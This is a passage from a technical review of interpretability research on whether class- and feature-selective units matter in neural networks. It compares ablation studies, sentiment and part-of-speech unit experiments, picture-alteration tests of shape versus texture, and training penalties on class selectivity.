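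Some of the difference follows from the method of ablation. A unit that is inactive on pictures of juncos can be very useful to a probe for identifying them. But setting that unit to zero changes nothing on those pictures, and Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on pictures of the class being tested. Fixing the unit at its average activation would have shown whether the network uses that inactivity. Zeroing a very active unit also removes more activation than zeroing a weakly active one, so it is unsurprising that magnitude matters.

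Still, the study helps explain why selectivity alone has been a poor predictor of how much a unit matters. In AlexNet, the most selective band contained one group of units that mattered greatly and three that mattered much less, so averaging them shows only a weak link between selectivity and importance. The selectivity index is likely to mix units in the same way because it ignores how strongly they respond.

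The most important group of units also appeared in different layers for different classes. For bookcases it was in the third convolutional layer, and removing it lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places. For juncos it was in the second fully connected layer, and the drop never exceeded 60 places. Hayne and colleagues tested AlexNet on 50 classes but the other networks on only eight. They also say that selectivity for low-level features may work differently. A study of features should therefore record how strongly each unit responds as well as how selectively, and compare units with similar response strengths.

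### Later work on transformers and sound

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, and many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and pass information between them. Researchers have looked for important units in these networks too, often without removing every unit in turn. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) estimates the effect of replacing a unit's activation $h_u$ with its average $\bar{h}_u$ by

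$$\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_u}(h_u - \bar{h}_u)\right|$$

Here $z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. The fraction is the rate at which the score changes with the unit's activation, and the bracket is how far the ablation would move that activation. If the score rises by 0.5 when the activation rises by 1, and the activation is 4 above its average, the estimated effect is 2. This takes far less computation than rerunning the network for every unit, but it assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate, which may not hold for a large change in activation.

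For each class, the experimenters selected the 50 units in the network's last block with the largest estimated effect on that class, then measured how well each unit separated that class from the others. This reverses the order of the 2018 experiments, which measured selectivity first and then tested importance. The method can show whether important units are selective, but it leaves out selective units that don't matter, which were the surprising finding in 2018.

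*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) follows chains of influential units from layer to layer and reports that certain units recur in the chains for pictures of one class. This fits the finding that a small set of units accounts for much of a network's performance on a class. However, this result also concerns classes rather than features, and one would most expect units to specialise by class in the last blocks of a classifier.

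*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) comes closer to the older design. It compares removing class-specific units from a general-purpose audio network with removing random units. For recordings of emotional speech, removing the class-specific units lowered accuracy for anger and happiness, while random removal had smaller, scattered effects. For music, removing the class-specific units improved accuracy on country and pop, while random removal changed nothing. The paper suggests that the network had relied too heavily on those units and had misclassified some recordings as a result. Units can therefore matter because they reduce accuracy, and a study that counts only losses in accuracy after removal would miss them.

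## Experiments on features that are not classes

Most ablation studies rank units by how they respond to classes. In *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, Ukita (2018) responded to Morcos and colleagues by studying a feature that ordinary classifiers don't output, the angle of an edge. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary in *Selectivity considered harmful*, convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units tended to do better on new pictures, and ablating highly orientation-selective units lowered accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos give the direction of the effect but not the size of the drop, the networks used or how Ukita measured orientation selectivity.

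Experimenters usually measure orientation selectivity with gratings. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* reports such measurements for three small networks, each trained on a million patches of natural images. All three networks learned edge-like filters, but the units were more selective in the sparse coding network, where units compete with one another. Because units with similar filters can differ in selectivity, an experimenter has to measure each unit's responses.

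Ukita's correlation between networks is weaker evidence than the ablations, because whatever makes a network better may also make its units more orientation-selective. The ablations don't have this problem, since they compare units that the experimenter has removed.

### Whether an edge is too simple a feature

Leavitt and Morcos accept that Ukita's study shows the importance of some types of selectivity, but they caution that orientation is "far less abstract" than a class because it is a specific property of the image, not a meaningful concept. Ukita's result is enough to show that the class finding doesn't extend to every feature. However, it may not apply to features like fur and wheels, which are more abstract than edges and could behave more like classes.

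Abstract features also tend to matter to fewer classes. A detector for vertical edges can help with nearly every class, so removing it should lower overall accuracy, whereas removing the bed unit barely lowered it. If an experiment measures only overall accuracy, edge detectors could therefore seem important and bed detectors unimportant, even if each is equally necessary for the pictures it responds to.

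Layer depth is a more serious problem, because edge detectors are most common in the early layers, where ablation does more damage. Leavitt and Morcos don't mention whether Ukita compared units within each layer.

Even within a layer, units that are less selective for angle may be selective for something else. Rafegas and colleagues found that many first-layer units in VGG-M are colour-selective, and a unit that responds to a patch of plain colour has no preferred angle. Ukita's comparison may therefore have been partly between edge-selective and colour-selective units. It would then show that edges matter more than colours for recognising objects, which is plausible but isn't evidence that selectivity itself matters. An experimenter could check this by also measuring each unit's colour selectivity.

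Ukita's result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing concept-aligned units does less damage to overall accuracy. However, Broden has no labels for edge angle, so many of the units Ukita counted as selective would probably have had low concept alignment. Both results could be correct if edge detectors matter more to overall accuracy than object detectors.

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda and colleagues (2020) found that deleting some of the units selective for objects, which are among the more abstract features, improved classification. They warn against concluding that such units are useless, because networks did better with a mixture of selective and unselective units.

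An abstract feature can matter even when it is not a class. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes face-selective units in a network trained by contrastive learning, which compares pictures with one another and needs no class labels. The experimenters counted units as face-selective if they responded at least twice as strongly to faces, then silenced them as a group. The correlation between the units' activation and the change in recognition was −0.61, so stronger activation went with a larger loss. This correlation concerns how strongly the units respond, not how selective they are. Silencing face-selective units in the first five layers also greatly weakened the response to faces in the sixth, which suggests that later face units depend on earlier ones.

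*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper et al., 2025) tests whether networks recognise objects in poses missing from those objects' training images. Networks did better when training included a larger number of other objects in those poses, but only if the new pose was a rotation of a familiar one within the image plane. Cooper and colleagues suggest, with supporting data, that units tuned to features shared by familiar and unfamiliar objects make this possible, which is one reason feature detectors might help with new pictures.

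### The sentiment unit

Researchers had also looked for feature-selective units in language models. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. A linear classifier trained on the network's activations reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a small, much-studied set of texts labelled by sentiment, where the previous best was 90.2%. A single unit in the network seemed to hold almost all of the sentiment signal.

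In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested how much the classifier depended on the sentiment unit by training classifiers on all of the network's units, on all but that unit, and on that unit alone.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Full-length film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
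| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The classifier is nearly as accurate with only the sentiment unit as with all the units, and it also loses little accuracy when only that unit is removed. OpenAI was therefore right that the unit is highly informative, but the other units together hold much the same information. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed units in order of their weight in the classifier, largest first, accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment unit alone until only about 100 units were left.

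They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 random units, and most did better than the sentiment unit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each classifier used 100 units instead of one. When they trained their own copy of the network, a similar unit appeared with the opposite sign, so the original was not an accident of one training run.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's input and left the language model intact. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the language model relies on the unit to predict the next character. They also retrained the classifier after every removal, so it could learn to use the same information from other units.

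### Units for parts of speech

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, looked for units that respond to linguistic features, such as whether a word is a verb. They used translation networks and language models, neither of which has such labels as outputs. For each word $x_i$ with label $l_i$, they trained a linear classifier on the network's activations by minimising

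$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

$\theta$ is the classifier's weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second pushes small weights to zero. The third spreads weight over units that carry similar information. Without it, one of several nearly identical units could get all the weight, and the rest would look unimportant.

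Dalvi and colleagues ranked units by the size of their weights. They then kept only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked units, set the others to zero, and tested the classifier without retraining it. The table shows its accuracy for English, where "meaning" stands for labels for a word's role in the meaning of a sentence.

| Network and feature | All units | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
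|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, part of speech | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| Translation, meaning | 90.1% | 51.5% | 16.3% | 74.2% | 20.7% |
| Language model, part of speech | 92.9% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 72.4% | 24.7% |
| Language model, meaning | 86.0% | 49.7% | 21.9% | 65.2% | 25.1% |

The gaps are large, but the design partly guarantees them. Units with large weights have more influence on the classifier by definition, so keeping them will usually preserve more of its accuracy. The table confirms that the ranking is sensible for the classifier, but it doesn't show whether the translation network depends on those units.

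The units may also respond to particular words more than to grammar. Giving each English word its most common part of speech, regardless of the sentence, is right 91.6% of the time, only 1.9 points below the classifier that uses all units. Of the ten words that most activate a unit Dalvi and colleagues label "month", nine are names of months and the other is "presidential".

A second experiment was closer to the 2018 design. Dalvi and colleagues set increasing shares of units to zero inside the translation networks and language models themselves, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and measured how well the networks did their own tasks. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos summarise the study as finding that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

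### Why the two language studies disagree

Leavitt and Morcos write that the two findings "seem challenging to reconcile". The difference in method explains much of the apparent conflict. Suppose ten units each have an activation of 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. A classifier gives the first unit a weight of 11 and each of the other nine a weight of 1, and labels a review positive when the weighted total is above 10. A positive review gives a total of 20. Without the first unit the total is 9, so the classifier gets every positive review wrong. If the experimenter then retrains the classifier, the other nine weights can rise to 2, which brings the total to 18 and fully restores accuracy.

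Dalvi and colleagues left the classifier unchanged, while Donnelly and Roegiest retrained it, so the same unit could look important in one study and dispensable in the other. One study also removed only a single unit, while the other removed up to 90% of them.

The choice of feature may also matter. Dalvi and colleagues found that information about verbs and places was spread over more units than information about small, fixed groups of words, such as determiners ("the") and conjunctions ("but", "and"). The same ablation could therefore damage some features more than others in one network.

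Later work, mostly outside language, has clarified the distinction between information and reliance. Hayne and colleagues showed that in image classifiers, removing some units that are useful to a linear probe makes no difference to the network. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) describes a similar redundancy in a simple model of visual area V1, whose filters feed a classifier that separates faces from other objects. Keeping only the most consistently useful filters gave the same accuracy as keeping all of them, but removing those filters reduced accuracy surprisingly little because the rest could compensate. Neither result establishes whether the sentiment unit matters to its language model.

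Donnelly and Roegiest also changed the text itself, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 52.2% for a classifier that used the network's activations at the end of the text, but stayed near 89% for one that used the average activations over the whole text. The first classifier evidently depended on the last word or so, which removing single units had not revealed.

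### Removing the feature from the picture

The same approach works for images, where an experimenter can remove a feature from the picture without changing the network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* to dispute the well-known claim that these convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues had made that claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They created pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

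Burgert and colleagues object that the "texture" in these pictures also included colour and pieces of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which favours a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A forced choice between two features shows which one a network follows when they conflict, but the network could still depend heavily on the other in ordinary pictures.

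They therefore altered one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller shapes because each piece is only about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting each picture to greyscale.

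The test used 50 photographs for each of 16 broad categories, such as aeroplanes and knives. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals, for people and for five of the 12 networks.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
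|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape did the most damage in every network, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the increase from 27.6% to 61.8% must come from training. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people.

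### How much the figures settle

The two sides partly agree. Reducing texture harmed the ResNet-50 with basic training slightly more than disrupting the overall outline did, which fits the 2019 claim that such networks rely less than people do on the shape of the whole object. The disagreement is mainly about small shapes, such as a wheel or an ear, which shuffling breaks up and which partly counted as texture in the 2019 pictures.

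The comparison between local shape and texture is also uneven. When Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations on 800 photographs, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture by their measures, while the six-by-six shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. A stronger blur left 35% of the texture, though only 66% of the shape, and they report that their alternative methods gave similar patterns. This makes the conclusion more credible, but the figures in the table still don't directly measure how much more a network relies on shape.

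Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, and these may cause a network to fail. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the test. The better scores of networks trained this way may come partly from training on damaged pictures.

Testing on 16 categories probably understates how much colour and texture matter for ImageNet's thousand classes. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, and telling a bird from a boat needs less detail than telling two kinds of bird apart. VGG-M kept only about two thirds of its accuracy when Rafegas and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to grey, though some of the difference may be because VGG-M is an older network.

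How much a network relies on a feature also depends on what it classifies. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five sets of medical images and five sets of aerial or satellite photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest images that were already grey, and the networks for aerial and satellite photographs depended more on texture. Texture-selective units might therefore be important for classifying fields but not pets.

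### From reliance on a feature to the importance of a unit

The main weakness of single-unit ablation is that near-copies of the ablated unit can compensate for its loss. Altering the picture avoids this, because removing the fur, for example, affects every fur unit at once. The method also works for features that no single unit represents.

Redundancy between features remains a problem, since a network that normally uses fur may still recognise a cat by its ears when the fur is suppressed. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by suppressing two features at once. Networks did best when only shape was left, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only colour.

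The figures also can't show which units carry the feature. One network might have ten units that respond only to texture, and another might spread the same information over 200 units that each respond to several features. Both could lose 20 points of accuracy when the texture is removed.

*Color for object recognition* (2020) reports that three networks performed best on the colours to which their filters responded most. Pictures that activated colour-sensitive filters were also more likely to be misclassified after their colours were changed. This suggests that the colour-sensitive filters contribute to the decision, but changing the colours affects every other unit too.

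Combining the two interventions would directly test whether texture-selective units carry the texture information a network uses. Suppose removing texture from the pictures lowers the network's accuracy by 20 points. If the texture-selective units carry that information, ablating them should lower accuracy on ordinary pictures by about as much, and removing the texture afterwards should lower it little further. If other units carry it, the ablation will have little effect, and removing the texture will still lower accuracy by nearly 20 points.

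### The designs compared

The studies differ in the feature, the score used to choose units, the intervention and the outcome.

| Study | Feature | Score | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukita | Angle of edges | Orientation selectivity | Ablating units | Accuracy fell more without the selective units |
| Donnelly and Roegiest | Sentiment | Weight in a linear classifier | Deleting one unit from the classifier's input and retraining | Almost no change in accuracy |
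| Dalvi and colleagues | Parts of speech and meaning | Weight in a linear classifier | Zeroing all but the top or bottom units, without retraining | Accuracy was much higher with the top units |
| *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* | Faces | Response at least twice as strong | Silencing groups of units | Recognition fell more where activation was stronger |
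| Burgert and colleagues | Shape, texture and colour | None | Altering the pictures | Accuracy fell most without local shape |

Of these, Ukita's study is closest to the 2018 experiments, because it compares more selective units with less selective ones in image classifiers. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos describe a stricter experiment, using curves as the example. If curve selectivity in single units is necessary, ablating a curve-selective unit should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to the unit's selectivity. The experimenter would also remove a direction that represents curves across many units. If that lowered accuracy more than removing the single units, the network would depend more on the combination of units than on any one curve-selective unit.

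## Changing training to see whether selectivity is needed

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To find out, experimenters have to train new networks in which selective units are unusually rare or common. Leavitt and Morcos did this for class selectivity by adding the selectivity index to the training objective.

### A penalty on class selectivity

Training normally minimises a loss that is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct class. *Selectivity considered harmful* adds a second term:

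$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \frac{1}{U_l}\sum_u SI_u$$

In the first term, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The second term averages the class selectivity index $SI_u$ of each unit $u$ over the $U_l$ units of each layer $l$, then over the $L$ layers, so that late layers with many units don't dominate. Training lowers selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and raises it when $\alpha$ is positive. This works because the index is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it.

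Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each value of $\alpha$. They used a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and two architectures on CIFAR-10. During training they computed the index on one batch of pictures at a time. A batch had 4,096 pictures for Tiny ImageNet, or about 20 per class, and 256 for CIFAR-10, or about 26 per class.

| Network | Usual mean selectivity | Mean selectivity with the penalty | Effect on accuracy |
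|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.03 | Fell by about 1% |

All three networks evidently learn much more class selectivity than they need. The evidence that the excess is harmful is weaker, because accuracy improved in only one of them. That network was trained on at most 500 pictures per class and got barely half of its test pictures right, and the penalty may have helped simply by making the training pictures harder to memorise.

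Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the smallest value of $\alpha$ tested. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two uninteresting explanations for the drop. One was that units were dying. Many in the ResNet-20 did die, but accuracy still collapsed with a version of ReLU that prevents this. The other was that units reached a high index by responding to almost no pictures, but most units in the ResNet-20 still responded to over 80% of pictures when accuracy had already dropped by 5%.

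A shortage of units may be part of the reason. The first block of a ResNet-18 has 64 feature maps per layer, so if each responded to only one class, at least 136 of the 200 classes would have no unit of their own in that layer. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and accuracy fell even faster there, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation.

Leavitt and Morcos also applied the penalty to only part of each network. Lowering selectivity in the first three layers improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and made little or no difference on CIFAR-10. Lowering it in the last three layers improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by less than half a percentage point at best and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. They conclude that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones, which agrees with the ablation results for the ResNet-50. Raising selectivity was harmful in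 both the early and late layers, although one might expect it to help in the late ones.

Changing class selectivity affects how well networks classify altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. Meta AI (2020) reports that networks with less class selectivity were less affected by blur and noise but more vulnerable to deliberately manipulated pictures. Whether selectivity is harmful therefore depends partly on which pictures are used in the test.

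### Whether selectivity had moved to other directions

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing selectivity by rotating the layer so that class-selective directions no longer line up with single units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding weighted combinations of their units that vary together. Rotating a layer doesn't change the result. If the penalty had only rotated the layers, a network trained with it should have been about as similar to an ordinary network as to another network trained with the same penalty. Instead, it was less similar to the ordinary networks at every strength except the weakest one tested on Tiny ImageNet, and stronger penalties widened the gap. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the layers, but this check can't show that the additional change was in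 selectivity.

The second check is more direct. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation that gave the highest mean selectivity index on one set of pictures, then scored the rotated layer on another set. This estimates the most class selectivity that any set of perpendicular directions could have. The estimate fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single units to other directions. It always stayed above the selectivity of the units themselves, as expected from a search for the highest value. The search ran for at most 3,500 steps, so it may have missed a better rotation.

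In the last two convolutional layers, the estimate was almost the same at every strength of the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so some directions must separate the classes. Near the output, then, the penalty probably moved much of the selectivity from units to other directions, and class-selective units may be unnecessary there.

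### What the penalty does to feature detectors

Leavitt and Morcos measured only class selectivity in these networks, not selectivity for edges, textures or parts. The penalty must affect detectors of rare features most, because they have the highest class selectivity index. With 200 classes, a perfect detector has an index of 0.91 if ten classes have its feature, 0.35 if about 97 have it and 0.12 if about 157 have it. The penalty therefore strongly affects a beak detector but barely affects a detector for vertical edges, which are present in nearly every class.

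This gives some indirect evidence about features. In the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, mean class selectivity fell to about 0.01, while accuracy fell by about 2%. Even a perfect detector for a feature found in nine of the ten classes would have a class selectivity index of 0.06. The network therefore can't have many clean detectors for features that only some classes have, such as wheels or fur, yet it still classifies nearly as well as before.

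But adding a constant to all of a detector's activations also lowers its index, without losing any information. The search for the best rotation partly corrects for this by subtracting each direction's lowest activation before computing the index. Without feature labels, it is impossible to know how many wheel detectors disappeared and how many only gained a constant. Edge detectors, which help to distinguish classes only in combination, could have survived the penalty unchanged.

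### Selectivity early in training

Ranadive and colleagues followed ResNet-50s through training on ImageNet to find out why networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks of layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), and was already high after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the way through that epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

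They also ablated channels at different points in training. In the first and third blocks, removing the most selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the damage from removing random channels hardly changed. The second block showed this less clearly. In the first and third blocks, though, removing random channels did more damage than removing the selective ones throughout training, even in the early epochs.

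Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the early rise is necessary by applying Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three blocks with $\alpha = -20$.

| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | About the same |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, but caught up by about epoch 20 |

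The penalty was very strong at $\alpha = -20$, where a mean index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while a network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of only 6.9. The penalty might have done harm by outweighing the classification loss, but this is probably not the main reason, because the same penalty did little harm when applied from epoch 1 onwards, by which point the classification loss would already have been lower. A penalty with $\alpha = -1$ made little difference even when applied from the start of training.

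Ranadive and colleagues call the early rise in selectivity critical to successful training. But the networks in the third row of the table missed this rise and still caught up once the penalty ended, which suggests that the rise is helpful but not critical. It seems to help a network reach a state in which it no longer needs much selectivity. Raising selectivity above its usual level in the first epoch, or in the first four, also lowered accuracy.

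They speculate that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so all its layers begin by learning the same crude shortcuts for identifying the classes. In support, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more similar in the first few epochs than later, though this similarity would also be compatible with other explanations.

Ablating finished networks could not have shown that the first epoch is important. Feature detectors might also matter only at some stages of training, perhaps different ones from class-selective units. An edge detector in the first layer, for example, could be necessary both while the later layers are learning and afterwards.

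### Training units to detect features

Other researchers have changed training to make units more selective for features. In 2018, Zhang, Wu and Zhu introduced interpretable convolutional networks, in which training pushes filters towards particular object parts. In 2020, Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening, which aligns a layer's axes with concepts chosen in advance.

High accuracy in such networks would not contradict the harm that Leavitt and Morcos found, because they pushed units towards classes rather than features. A unit pushed towards a single class helps mainly with that class, but a unit that detects heads can help to recognise every animal. Forcing 64 units to detect 64 features could still leave the next layer enough information to separate 200 classes, since each class can have its own combination of features.

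Differences in layer and strength are less convincing explanations. Part detectors belong in late layers, but raising class selectivity in the last three layers alone still lowered accuracy. Strength matters too, but even the weakest push towards class selectivity did harm. If pushing units towards parts at a similar strength in the same layers did no harm, the most likely reason would be that the target was parts rather than classes.

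High accuracy wouldn't show that feature selectivity is useful, either. Concept whitening changes which axis represents a concept, and later layers can often compensate for such a change, as the retrained layers did when Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet. A network could therefore keep its accuracy when concept whitening moves each concept onto its own axis, even if that alignment doesn't help the network.

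### Recognising objects from new viewpoints

Most of these experiments use test pictures that resemble the training pictures, but selective units might matter more in unfamiliar conditions. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name an object's category and viewing angle, but left some combinations out of training. A network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

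For each unit, the researchers computed the class selectivity index twice, once for categories and once for viewpoints. Viewpoint is a property of the picture and not a kind of object, so this comes close to using the index for a feature, although viewpoint is also one of the outputs here. They then measured whether a category-selective unit responds equally from every angle:

$$I = 1 - \left(\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j\right)$$

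Here $a_j$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred category from viewpoint $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit's specialisation score is $\sqrt{S \cdot I}$, where $S$ is its selectivity index. They scored viewpoint-selective units the same way, with category and viewpoint swapped.

Suppose there are three viewpoints. A unit that responds 1 to a Thunderbird from the front and 0 to everything else has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialisation score is 0. A unit that responds 1, 1 and 0.8 to a Thunderbird from the three viewpoints, and 0.1 to every other car, has a selectivity of 0.81 and an invariance of 0.8, so its specialisation score is about 0.8. The class index alone would rank the first unit higher, though only the second could help recognise a Thunderbird from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

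With the number of training pictures fixed, networks that saw more combinations of category and viewpoint did better on those left out of training and had higher specialisation scores. Separate networks for category and viewpoint also did much better on the missing combinations than one shared network, and had more specialised units. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. Madan and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes this kind of generalisation possible, but their evidence is a correlation. Seeing a car from more angles could improve recognition and make units more invariant without one causing the other.

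Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) went further and tried to produce invariant units, in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*. One of their methods adds a term to the loss for pairs of pictures $x$ and $x'$ of the same category:

$$\lambda\,\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the activations of the last layer with a ReLU, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The term is small when two pictures of the same category produce similar activations, even if the angle or lighting differs. The ordinary classification loss keeps different categories apart. The other two methods were to train for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 and to adjust a setting of batch normalisation.

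They tried each method on four datasets at three levels of variety in the training images, for a total of 36 comparisons with ordinary training. The table groups these by whether the method raised the combined score for selectivity and invariance.

| Method | Accuracy rose when the score rose | Accuracy rose when the score didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss term | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Longer training | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
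| Batch normalisation setting | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

Accuracy was measured on unfamiliar combinations of category and condition, and the largest gain was 22.2 percentage points. The extra term succeeded ten times out of ten, which is the best evidence in this group of studies that invariant units help, because the term acts directly on invariance. The totals are less conclusive. If the comparisons were independent and the score were unrelated to accuracy, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

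Across all datasets and methods, the score's correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar combinations was 0.891. Part of this correlation may come from differences between the datasets, since an easy dataset could raise both numbers. Sakai and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on unfamiliar combinations in a separate trial, which requires having pictures of such combinations. They point out that accuracy often improved without a rise in the score, so another mechanism may also contribute.

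Cooper and colleagues measured invariance in the second-to-last layer of networks that had to tell 50 objects apart. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the objects from every angle and the rest from only a few. If $a$ is a unit's average activation for an object in familiar poses and $b$ its average in unfamiliar ones, the invariance score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{b - a}{b + a}\right|$$

The fraction is the two-group selectivity index with familiar and unfamiliar poses as the groups, so an invariant unit is one that is not selective for pose. The researchers counted only cases where both averages were above the 95th percentile of activity, because a unit that barely responds to either group can also look invariant.

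Networks with higher invariance scores recognised objects in unfamiliar poses more accurately. When the networks had seen an object from every angle, accuracy was near its maximum regardless of invariance score. An experiment that tests only familiar conditions could therefore miss the benefit of invariant units. The result held across several kinds of network, including a vision transformer, but it too is a correlation, because Cooper and colleagues didn't remove or alter any units.

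These findings don't show that class selectivity itself is useful. The combined score of Sakai and colleagues can rise because units become more invariant, even if their selectivity stays the same. But networks with less class selectivity performed better under blur and noise. It would help to raise selectivity and invariance separately and test each network on both new viewpoints and blurred pictures.

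### A penalty on feature selectivity

The easiest first step would be to measure feature selectivity in networks trained with the class penalty, using gratings to check whether edge detectors remained and recoloured photographs to check for colour detectors. If class selectivity had fallen by two thirds while orientation selectivity stayed the same, the results of Leavitt and Morcos would have little bearing on edge detectors. If both had fallen, networks would seem to need little of either.

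The full experiment would train new networks with a penalty on feature selectivity. Intersection over union isn't suitable as the score, because its threshold gives training nothing to work with: a small change in activation usually leaves the unit's active region exactly as it was. The two-group index is differentiable, but a unit can lower it by adding a constant. The correlation $r_{u,f}$ between the activation of unit $u$ and a label that is 1 when feature $f$ is present and 0 when it is absent avoids both problems. It also reaches 1 for a perfect detector however rare the feature is. The loss would then be

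$$-\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \frac{1}{U_l}\sum_u \max_f r_{u,f}^2$$

As before, a negative $\alpha$ would make units less selective, and a positive $\alpha$ would make each unit more selective for the feature it already matches best.

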